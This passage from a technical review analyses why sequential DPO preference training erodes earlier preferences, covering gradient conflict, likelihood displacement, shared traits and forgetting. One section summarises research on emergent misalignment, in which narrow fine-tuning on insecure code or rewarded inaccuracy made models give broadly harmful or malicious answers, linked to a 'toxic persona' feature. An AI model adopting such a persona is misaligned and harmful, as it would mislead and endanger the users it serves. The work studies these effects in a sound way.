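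The pattern is weaker than it looks. The ratio and the percentage change both divide by the earlier margin, so a small earlier margin inflates both. The order with the higher ratio had the larger absolute change in only two of the four datasets. The difference in accuracy for UltraFeedback is also within sampling error. The runs therefore provide clearer evidence that a small margin is vulnerable than they do for premise 3, which states that a stronger later objective changes the earlier margins more.

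### Dominating gradients in joint training

Much of the research on unequal objectives concerns joint training, where every update combines them. Yu and colleagues argued in 2020 that conflicting gradients do serious harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. They called this combination the "tragic triad".

The length of a gradient matters only when the gradients conflict, as a small example shows. If the weaker objective has gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$, of length 1, and the stronger one has $(10, 0)$, their cosine is −0.6 and their average is $(4.7, 0.4)$. The average has an inner product of −2.5 with the weaker gradient, so a step along it makes the weaker objective worse. If the stronger gradient is only $(1, 0)$, the average is $(0.2, 0.4)$ and the inner product is +0.2, so both objectives improve despite the conflict. If the weaker gradient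 is $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the stronger one, the inner product is +0.5 whether the stronger gradient has length 1, 10 or 1,000.

When two objectives with a negative gradient cosine are trained jointly, the weaker one gets worse, to first order, if the stronger gradient is more than $-1/\cos$ times as long as the weaker one. At the cosine of −0.007 that Bhandari and colleagues measured in HH-RLHF, the stronger gradient would have to be about 143 times as long. Stage 2 of a sequential run has no such threshold because its update leaves out the earlier gradient, so even a slight conflict goes uncorrected.

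Yu and colleagues' method changes both the length and the direction of gradients, and they also tested the two separately on simulated robot tasks. A version that changed only the lengths did about as well as an older technique that only rescales gradients. It did much worse than the full method, so correcting the imbalance alone was evidently not enough.

Large imbalances occur in language models. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on several tasks at once, sampling each task equally often. In one model, the squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics problems. For simple arithmetic, it was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics, although the model had little left to learn about arithmetic after early training. Neither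 rewards nor response lengths explained the imbalance. Sampling tasks in proportion to their gradient lengths lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons. A long gradient is therefore poor evidence that the model can still learn much from a task.

Some methods for training several preferences together correct for this imbalance. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) divides each objective's gradient by a power of its length. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) applies the idea to DPO. It scales the gradients by their losses, then uses the scaled gradients to choose each objective's weight. The paper also notes that imbalance can arise between gradients of equal length. If four objectives such as helpfulness and coherence agree and harmlessness conflicts with them, a plain average favors the majority.

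Other corrections change how the data is chosen. In a total score, a big improvement in one objective can hide a serious decline in a different one, so *MINT* (2026) changes how DPO selects its pairs and nothing else. The correction was greatest where the reference model was most unbalanced. Vu and colleagues compared several selection methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, using the same number of labels for each. With one method that ignores which objective a label serves, Qwen3.5-9B reached an average reward of 8.56, but only 1.58 on its worse objective. With their own method, which tracks each objective separately, the model reached 10.72 and 6.74.

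Such methods also address imbalance between gradients that don't conflict. *ORPG* (2026) trains models on helpfulness and safety together, and most of its improvement came from adjusting the contributions of compatible gradients, with less from handling conflicting ones. So in joint training, imbalance can make a model learn an objective too slowly even without conflict. But in Stage 2, the model has already learned the earlier objective, and it loses those gains only if updates push it in the wrong direction.

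### Unequal amounts of data

Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *φ-DPO*, address imbalance in models that learn a sequence of tasks involving images and text. Some groups of examples within a task are much larger than others. If group $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of the data where a balanced dataset would have $q'_k$, and its average gradient is $m_k$, the imbalance shifts the DPO gradient by

$$\sum_k (q_k-q'_k)\,m_k .$$

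Large groups therefore have too much influence. The proposed remedy multiplies each pair's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p=\sigma(m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct preference. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary DPO. With $\gamma=2$, the gradient with respect to $m$ is about 800 times as large for a pair at $p=0.5$ as for one at $p=0.95$, compared with 10 times as large in ordinary DPO.

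Truong and colleagues prove that the shift disappears as $\gamma$ grows without limit. They acknowledge that the gradients disappear too, which makes the guarantee less useful than it sounds. The factor depends on how hard a pair is, not on the size of its group, so it helps small groups only if their pairs are harder for the model.

In the tests on five subject areas in sequence, accuracy on earlier areas fell by an average of 1.33 points with ordinary DPO, 0.37 with $\gamma=2$, and 1.29 with $\gamma=5$, so more emphasis on hard pairs was not always better. The results suggest that how pairs are weighted can affect forgetting, but the imbalance was between groups of examples, not between an earlier and a later preference. The training also used DPO to preserve old answers and supervised learning to teach new ones.

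Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that further training makes a model revert towards whichever dataset was larger. They treat a language model as a compression program for all its training data and study what happens when a small new dataset joins a large and a medium one. Under their assumptions, the change in the model's fit to each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

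$$|D_i|\times\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(i)\approx\text{constant}.$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(i)$ is the change in the distance between the model's output distribution and that dataset's. The paper compares this to springs in series, where the same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as preference training, the model's fit to the preference data would change 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

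The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets jointly, whereas the later stages of sequential training don't use the older data. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation.

Reversion doesn't fit the HH-RLHF losses well either. The two stages had equal amounts of data, so dataset size cannot explain why helpfulness lost more than harmlessness. The base model was trained on a much larger dataset, but reverting towards that model would bring margins back towards zero. Harmlessness training lowered the helpful margin to −0.508 when it started from the base model, where there was nothing to revert to.

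The experiments by Ji and colleagues also complicate the buffer account, because models trained on more positive examples deteriorated faster when later trained on a few negative ones. This may be partly because supervised training produces large gradients on text to which the model assigns very low probability, so a strong earlier preference leads to a strong correction. Sequential DPO largely avoids this by resetting the reference model.

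### An experiment that varies strength alone

Bhandari and colleagues never varied signal strength on its own. Even HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which they used with the same training settings, differ in prompts, responses and annotators.

Adding random label errors would isolate the effect of signal strength quite well. One could train Stage 1 on five versions of the harmlessness pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs. The prompts, responses and number of steps would stay the same. If the model fits the noise rate correctly, the margins for the four noisy versions should settle near 2.2, 1.4, 0.85 and 0.41. Every version would then go through an identical Stage 2, and the evaluation would use held-out pairs with correct labels.

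Helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF raises harmlessness, so Stage 2 needs different data. The helpfulness data from HH-RLHF might work, if a trial on the base model confirmed that training on them lowers the margin on these pairs. If the buffer account is right, the margin should fall by about the same amount in every version, while accuracy falls most in the noisiest ones. A fall in proportion to the starting margin would suggest instead that Stage 2 shrinks all preferences by a common factor. The noisy versions might also end Stage 1 in regions of different curvature, so the experiment would need to measure curvature too.

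A second set of runs would keep Stage 1 fixed and add label errors to Stage 2. Swapping half the labels leaves no later preference to learn, but training still changes the parameters. If the earlier margin fell as far as it does without the errors, the strength of the later preference could not be the cause.

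## Side effects on response probabilities and general traits

A preference pair ranks only two responses, but training on such pairs also changes the probabilities of other responses and can change general traits such as length, tone, caution and willingness to comply. Either change could weaken an earlier preference.

If harmlessness training makes a model more cautious on every prompt, its preferences will change on any helpfulness pair whose two responses differ in caution. This explanation concerns which behaviours change together, regardless of which parameters move, whereas parameter drift attributes the loss of earlier preferences to movement in particular parameters.

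### How both responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss decreases when the chosen response becomes more likely, but also when both responses become less likely and the rejected one's log-probability drops more. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, Never, No and Yes, and the training pair ranks No above Never. Each answer's score is a constant plus a shared parameter $h$ times a measure of how affirmative the answer is, which is −2 for Never, −1 for No and +1 for Yes. Raising $h$ by 1 increases No's score relative to Never's by $-1-(-2)=1$, so DPO raises $h$. That increase of 1 multiplies the weights of Never, No and Yes by $e^{-2}$, $e^{-1}$ and $e$, and dividing each new weight by the sum of the new weights gives the new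 probabilities. The table compares this with a model that has a separate score for each answer, where training raises No's score by 0.5 and lowers Never's by the same amount.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Log-ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 20% | 1.95 |
| After, shared parameter | 32% | 1.7% | 67% | 2.95 |
| After, separate scores | 82% | 4.3% | 14% | 2.95 |

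The DPO loss is the same in the last two rows, although one model now mostly answers "Yes". "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" and towards "No" also moves the model towards "Yes".

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed that the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall in real language models even as the loss falls. They call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer No to Never on a single prompt, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 on average, and the probability of Yes rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely, so the displacement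 was benign.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes of displacement, including limited model capacity, many training examples and the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. None of these is necessary, since Razin and colleagues found displacement with one prompt and one-word answers, and also in models that had not undergone supervised fine-tuning.

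For longer responses, they derived a score that predicts displacement from the similarity of the two responses inside the model:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h^{w}_k,\ \sum_k h^{l}_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^{w}_k\Big\|^2 .$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^l_k$ is the equivalent for the rejected response. When models were trained on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring subsets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. Pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score higher because hidden states of different responses usually have a positive inner product, so extra tokens add to the first term.

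Displacement can cause safety training to lower a model's refusal rate. Razin and colleagues had two chat models generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so those pairs contained no information about whether to refuse. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

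### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where the lost probability goes. Suppose the model's most likely response has a probability of 80%, the chosen response 15% and the rejected one 5%. A gradient step that only pushes down the rejected response raises the score of every other response in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the three scores change by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95, and the probabilities become 90.2%, 8.8% and 1.0%. The chosen response loses 6.2 percentage points, while the rejected one loses 4.0. The paper calls this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely and the model strongly favours one other response.

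DPO also pushes the chosen response up. With one-word answers and separate scores, the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly in the scores of all other answers, so the chosen answer becomes more likely, as in the last row of the table. The pushes may not cancel in longer responses, because once the two responses differ by a word, the model predicts the rest of each from different preceding text.

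Ren and Sutherland tested this by running DPO on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and tracking the probabilities of many kinds of response. Chosen responses, rejected responses, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the most likely token at each position of the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. These tokens need not form a sensible answer when strung together. They suggest that the effect could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

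Later papers extended these results. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test pairs as well as training pairs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applied the same analysis to reinforcement learning in which a model trains on its own answers. In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues argue that rejected responses cause squeezing in models that handle images when those responses are already very unlikely. DPO reduces the weight of well-ordered pairs, but they argue that it often does so too slowly to prevent squeezing.

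*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model with fixed input features. It shows that training a model to make a response less likely increases its prediction error fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply with respect to the output scores. This curvature is in output space, so it can be large whatever the curvature of the earlier loss in parameter space.

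*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a different optimisation problem that penalises departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best solution cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference value. The loss therefore permits this displacement, but the result does not establish that training must cause it.

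In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the side effects in a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on HH-RLHF. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 14.45 log units, as intended, but the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90. It fell by 26.35 for rejected responses and by 27.55 for unrelated ones, so unrelated responses lost slightly more than the responses training was meant to suppress. Their own method weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. With it, the gap grew by only 8.5 to 8.9, but chosen responses gained more than 1 log unit and unrelated ones lost less than 4.

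However, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that including a supervised term for the chosen response in the loss largely suppresses the decline in its probability. The probability can also fall during training and still end above its starting value. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of vision-language models, standard DPO first raised the implicit reward of chosen responses and then lowered it to about +2, still above the reference level of zero, while the implicit reward of rejected responses fell to −25.

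Stage 2 changes an earlier preference if it lowers the log-probabilities of the two responses by different amounts. In HH-RLHF, the helpful margin fell by 0.503, which corresponds to a difference of only 1.7 log units at $\beta=0.3$, so a slight imbalance between two large falls would be enough to produce it. Bhandari and colleagues report only differences between responses, so it is unknown whether such falls occurred. Their data also don't show why the UltraFeedback margins rose to about 15. The model may have become more likely to give the preferred answers, or less likely to give either answer in a pair. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately would settle this without further training.

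### Traits that both objectives change

Displacement explains how probability can leave a pair, but not why harmlessness training should lower preferred helpful responses more than rejected ones. A shared trait could explain that. If training changes how strongly the model favours each trait $k$ by an amount $s_k$, the margin of any pair changes by roughly

$$\Delta m\approx\sum_k s_k\,\big[t_k(y_w)-t_k(y_l)\big],$$

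where $t_k(y)$ is how strongly response $y$ shows the trait. Suppose harmlessness training adds 0.5 to the margin for each point of caution. A helpfulness pair whose chosen response scores 1 for caution and whose rejected response scores 3 then loses 1.0. A pair with equally cautious responses is unaffected, even if one response is far more helpful.

The best evidence for a shared trait in the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues comes from Stage 1, before the model had any trained preference to forget. In HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness alone lowered relative preference accuracy for harmlessness from the neutral 50% to 41.1%. Training on harmlessness alone lowered accuracy for helpfulness to 38.1%. The two datasets share almost no prompts and have no reversed labels between them, so each kind of training must have changed something that applies across prompts. Caution is a plausible candidate,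 but they did not measure any traits.

These cross-effects look hard to reconcile with gradient cosines near zero. A rough calculation shows how large the mismatch is. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the gradients of the two mean margins, and suppose that they stay constant and that training on each objective moves the parameters along its own gradient. Training on objective 2 then changes the margins in the ratio $u_1\cdot u_2 : \|u_2\|^2$, and training on objective 1 changes them in the ratio $\|u_1\|^2 : u_1\cdot u_2$. Multiplying the two relative cross-effects gives

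$$\frac{u_1\cdot u_2}{\|u_2\|^2}\times\frac{u_1\cdot u_2}{\|u_1\|^2}=\cos^2(u_1,u_2).$$

The amount of training and the lengths of the gradients cancel out. Random movement from small batches also has little effect on the result, because on average it leaves both margins unchanged to first order. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training raised the harmlessness margin by 0.925 and lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508, a ratio of −0.55. Helpfulness training raised the helpfulness margin by 0.731 and lowered the harmlessness margin by 0.362, a ratio of −0.50. The implied cosine is about −0.52.

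| Dataset, first and second objective | Change in the other margin per unit gained (training on first, on second) | Implied cosine | Measured mean cosines in Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless and helpful | −0.55, −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.004, −0.007 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity and coherence | −0.001, −0.39 | −0.02 | 0.000, −0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless and helpful | +0.05, +2.12 | +0.34 | −0.003, +0.028 |
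| UltraFeedback, instructions and honesty | +0.91, +1.15 | +1.03 | +0.004, −0.001 |

The calculation is crude because it ignores curvature and Adam's rescaling. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the result of 1.03 for UltraFeedback gives some idea of the error. The implied values also describe Stage 1, whereas the measured cosines come from Stage 2. Repeating the calculation with the Stage 2 changes in HH-RLHF gives −0.38, so the opposition does not seem to disappear once the model has learned one of the objectives.

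Noise from small batches could reconcile the two sets of numbers if it shrank the measured cosine to a little over 1% of its true value. The same-task baselines of Rao and Rachuri suggest similar shrinkage, although their model and task were different. For example, suppose each batch gradient has a component of 0.03 along a caution direction and a component of length 1 that depends on the particular prompts and points in a random direction. Two objectives that push caution in opposite directions would then have a typical batch cosine of about −0.001. Over 281 equal steps, the caution components add up to 8.4, while the random components largely cancel and reach a length of only about 16.8. Caution therefore accounts for a substantial part of the final displacement, even though it is barely detectable in any one batch.

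A shared trait can explain why the gradients of two objectives directly oppose each other. If a small step towards harmlessness makes the model more cautious, and this caution lowers the helpful margin, the two objectives oppose each other to first order. The trait would be a separate mechanism from this opposition only if it changed because of curvature, or if it began to affect the earlier preference only after the model had moved some distance.

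If a shared trait causes the changes in margin, it should also predict which pairs change. Researchers could test this by having another model rate each response in the test pairs for caution, tone and willingness to comply, measuring each response's length, and comparing the differences within each pair with the change in that pair's margin. If caution is responsible, margins should fall most where the rejected response is much more cautious than the chosen one, and stay about the same where the two are equally cautious. The large losses among the most confident helpfulness pairs would fit this explanation if those pairs also differed most in caution. Bhandari and colleagues already have the margin of every pair, so the test would need only the ratings.

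### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Supervised fine-tuning has produced the most dramatic side effects on general traits. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of selected questions, most of which had nothing to do with code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

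The controls show that the change was more than a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious. Training on secure code did not produce the effect either, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the training examples matters, not just their content. The effect was stronger when the test questions were formatted like the training data, so even a very broad trait does not appear equally on every prompt.

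Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a trait inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then added or subtracted each feature's direction in the hidden states. One feature, which they interpret as a "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Intervening in both directions gives better evidence of causation than a correlation would.

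In another experiment, closer to preference training, they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for answers that another model judged inaccurate, and broad misalignment again appeared. The training signal was a single number per answer, so the effect does not require example answers to imitate. A preference label also carries little information, so DPO could plausibly change a broad trait through a narrow set of comparisons. The cross-effects in HH-RLHF suggest that this can also happen with much milder changes.

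Training on HH-RLHF probably does not cause misalignment as severe as that in the emergent misalignment studies. Those studies trained models mostly on deliberately bad answers, many of them synthetic. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The preferred response in HH-RLHF is the more helpful or less harmful one, so there is no reason to expect training on it to strengthen a malicious persona. Nobody has tested whether any persona feature changed in Bhandari and colleagues' runs.

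The speed of recovery may carry over better to harmlessness training. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely, in some cases even when they were unrelated to alignment. If harmlessness training weakens helpfulness mainly by changing a general trait such as caution, a little training that reverses this change should restore much of the earlier preference, even on prompts it does not cover. If harmlessness training has instead damaged many separate preferences, recovery should depend much more on which prompts the new examples include.

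## Training without the earlier data

The last of the six candidate explanations is loss of exposure, meaning that Stage 2 contained no Stage 1 pairs to correct a preference that had begun to weaken. Unlike the other five proposed causes, missing data cannot change the model's parameters by itself.

A one-parameter model shows the effect of leaving out the earlier data. The earlier loss is $\tfrac12 a^2$, and Stage 1 ends at its minimum, $a=0$. Each Stage 2 step then moves $a$ by 0.1, either always in the same direction or in a random one. If the training also includes the earlier data, each step also reduces the distance from the minimum by a tenth. The table gives the earlier loss after 100 steps, averaged over many runs in the random case.

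| Effect of Stage 2 on $a$ | Without the earlier data | With the earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Random steps | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| Steps in one direction | 50 | 0.5 |

Training on the earlier data pulls $a$ back toward its earlier value when something moves it. Leaving those data out therefore makes a large difference, but only if something else moves $a$, such as opposing gradients, curvature, batch noise or a side effect. Loss of exposure is like signal imbalance in this respect.

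The experiments support this. All eight DPO runs lacked the earlier data, but the mean earlier margin rose in four of them, so the missing data cannot explain why the runs differed. Ung and colleagues found that accuracy on safety tasks fell more when the second task used a higher learning rate, although the safety data were absent at every rate.

In DPO, how strongly a replayed pair restores the earlier preference would depend on its margin. As the helpful margin in HH-RLHF fell from 0.731 to 0.228, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ of an average pair would have risen from 0.33 to 0.44, so replayed pairs would have counteracted the decline about a third more strongly by the end. A pair with a margin of 14 would have little effect until its margin had fallen to about 3. Replaying old pairs with the original reference model therefore protects the order of well-learned responses better than it protects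 the size of their margin.

### Absent labels and changed prompts

Loss of exposure to the earlier data usually occurs together with a shift in the prompt distribution, so the two are easy to confuse. In HH-RLHF, Stage 2 dropped the earlier preference labels and used almost entirely different prompts. In PKU-SafeRLHF, both objectives used a common pool of prompts, but harmlessness training included no helpfulness labels. Helpful accuracy fell there too, which suggests that a preference can weaken without a large change in prompts.

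Developers could also do the reverse by mixing a few Stage 1 pairs into a Stage 2 dataset about something else. Most prompts would then change, but the model would still train on some of the earlier data. The choice of prompts affects which of the model's behaviours Stage 2 changes, and including the earlier labels affects whether anything reverses those changes.

### A reference model that moves

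In Stage 2, DPO's reference model is normally the Stage 1 model, and DPO penalizes the trained model for moving away from it. This penalty applies only to Stage 2 responses, so the model can stay close to its reference on those responses and still drift on the Stage 1 prompts.

Damage can also accumulate over longer sequences, because the reference in Stage 3 is the Stage 2 model, including any damage that Stage 2 did. Suppose each new stage lowers an earlier margin of 0.731 by 0.1. The margin is gone after eight such stages, although none of them moved the model far from its own reference. If the changes instead vary randomly in sign, their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of stages and takes about 53 stages to reach 0.731.

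Comparing the current model with a frozen copy of the Stage 1 model on Stage 1 prompts would be a better safeguard than keeping the original base model as the reference. The base model would not help preserve the preference that Stage 1 added, because it never had that preference.

The moving reference may matter for models trained over many rounds. Its accumulated effect cannot explain the losses in HH-RLHF, because those runs had only two stages and used the Stage 1 model as the Stage 2 reference.

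### Rebound and relearning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a more detailed account of how later training undoes earlier training. They define an alignment score, the probability that the model's own answer to a prompt belongs to a set $\mathcal{A}$ of aligned answers:

$$S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{y:(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

In practice, another model judges which answers belong to the set.

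A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the scores of the tokens in the training data and lowers the scores of all tokens in proportion to their current probability. Huang and colleagues split the resulting change in $S$ into a driving force and a rebound force. The driving force comes from the increase, and it raises $S$ if the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The rebound force comes from the decrease, which is largest for the tokens the model already tends to produce. It usually lowers $S$ in a strongly aligned model and raises it in a strongly misaligned one.

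For one prompt and a one-token answer, the result is

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)^\top K\,p}_{\text{driving}}\;\underbrace{-\,(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)^\top K\,\pi}_{\text{rebound}}\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ is the distribution of answers in the training data, and $\pi$ is the model's own distribution. $\tilde\pi^+$ is the model's distribution over aligned answers only, and $\tilde\pi^-$ is its distribution over the rest. The kernel $K$ describes how much changing one token's score also changes the others. The full theorem sums similar terms over all token positions.

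Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 80% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely unsafe answers. Stage 2 trains it on those ten answers equally often. If each token's score changes independently ($K$ is the identity matrix), the two forces depend on how many different refusals the model uses.

| Equally likely refusals | Rebound | Driving | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.88 |
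| 2 | −0.38 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| 10 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.16 |

The model with a single stock refusal becomes unsafe more than five times as fast as the model with ten. The advantage of having ten depends on the kernel. If an update to one refusal changed all ten equally, the model with ten would rebound as strongly as the model with one.

"Force" is a slightly misleading word for the rebound. When the training data match the model's current answers, $p=\pi$ and the two terms cancel, so the model does not return to an earlier state by itself. The theorem is a first-order result, and the entries of $K$ are inner products between gradients of token scores. It therefore explains how gradients can come to oppose each other, and does not describe a mechanism that works without such opposition. It also assumes that the relative structure of $K$ stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Earlier tests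 supported this assumption for short runs of full fine-tuning on base models, but Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

The theorem covers only supervised fine-tuning. An intermediate lemma in the paper allows other losses, and one can insert the DPO gradient for a pair of one-token answers. The model's own distribution $\pi$ then enters once for the chosen answer and once for the rejected one, with opposite signs, and cancels. What remains is

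$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\;\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)^\top K\,(e_w-e_l),$$

where $e_w$ and $e_l$ mark the chosen and rejected tokens. There is no rebound term. In longer responses the cancellation is incomplete, so some rebound may return, but there is little reason to expect it to be as strong in DPO as in supervised fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues tested their predictions on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with 8,192 examples per stage. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base model was already safety-trained. The other two models were trained on safe answers in Stage 1 and unsafe ones in Stage 2, and they quickly returned to their original safety rate however long Stage 1 had lasted. Models trained on bad advice likewise lost most of their misalignment after a few steps on good advice. In these experiments, Stage 2 trained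 the opposite behavior from Stage 1, so ordinary gradient opposition would predict the same outcome.

Another experiment varied the refusals in Stage 1, from one fixed sentence to answers in ten different styles. Models trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster from the same starting level. This held even when Stage 2 used Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Of these tests, the Alpaca one comes closest to isolating the effect of no longer training on the earlier data. But the researchers had trained every model on Alpaca before Stage 1, so this Stage 2 returned the models to older data. Alpaca's answers also mostly comply with their instructions, so training on them itself pushes models toward compliance.

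The relearning experiments added a third stage that repeated the Stage 1 data. This stage started from a Stage 2 checkpoint whose alignment score had returned to within 0.005 of its original level for safety and sentiment, and within 0.03 for misalignment. Models with a longer Stage 1 relearned faster, which Huang and colleagues call rehearsal priming. To look for a trace of Stage 1 at those checkpoints, they measured the average log-probability per token that Gemma gave to the Stage 1 data. The table shows averages over their three seeds.

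| Stage 1 data | Base model | After 128 Stage 1 steps, then reversal | After 1,024 Stage 1 steps, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.04 |
| Positive film reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.86 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| Bad advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.14 |

The model behaved as it had at the start, but its probabilities still differed from the base model's. This fits the quick recovery of refusals that Guo and colleagues observed. However, some of the difference may come from Stage 2, because negative reviews are still film reviews, and training on them probably makes positive ones more likely too. A model trained only on the Stage 2 data would have been a better baseline. Huang and colleagues present all these results as consistent with their theory, but not as measurements of the two forces, which they consider intractable in models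 of this size.

### How much ordinary post-training forgets

If training without the earlier data were enough to cause heavy forgetting, ordinary post-training should destroy much of what a model learned in pretraining. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 30 models with the versions they came from, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It counts the questions that went from right to wrong and, separately, those that went from wrong to right, then subtracts the changes expected from guessing. With four options and accuracy falling from 80% to 70%, that correction is 2 percentage points.

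When Meta turned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B into the instruction-tuned version that Bhandari and colleagues used, 10.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 11.4% from wrong to right, with the correction applied. The model lost about a fifth of its correct answers but gained slightly more new ones, so the estimated share of questions it truly knew barely changed, from 54.5% to 55.1%.

Forgetting varied widely. It was 1.3% for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that further training had apparently changed very little, and 28.8% for OpenMath2, a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics. Some of the measured losses reflected the form of the answer rather than lost knowledge, since models trained to reason about code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program. These results concern knowledge rather than preferences, but they also suggest that how much a model forgets depends on the later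 training and not only on the lack of earlier data.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Training on answers that the current model generates, known as on-policy data, can limit the movement without using old data. Reinforcement learning normally does this, while supervised fine-tuning usually relies on answers from elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares the two methods across several tasks and model families and finds that models trained with reinforcement learning forget substantially less while still learning the new task well. The paper attributes this mainly to on-policy data rather than to the penalty for moving away from a reference model. It also suggests that sampling new answers only at the start of each epoch could provide much of the benefit.

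Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a reason why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In their experiments, forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. Suppose two answers solve a new problem equally well, and the base model gives the first 10% of the time and the second 0.1%. A model that always gives the first answer has a KL divergence of $\log 10\approx2.3$ from the base model, compared with 6.9 for the second. Reinforcement learning initially samples the first answer 100 times as often, so it tends to settle on that one. Supervised fine-tuning teaches whichever answer is in the dataset, which may be the second.

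Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting after both kinds of training. They compared finished models that also varied in data, starting point and amount of training, and these variations could hide a difference that controlled comparisons reveal.

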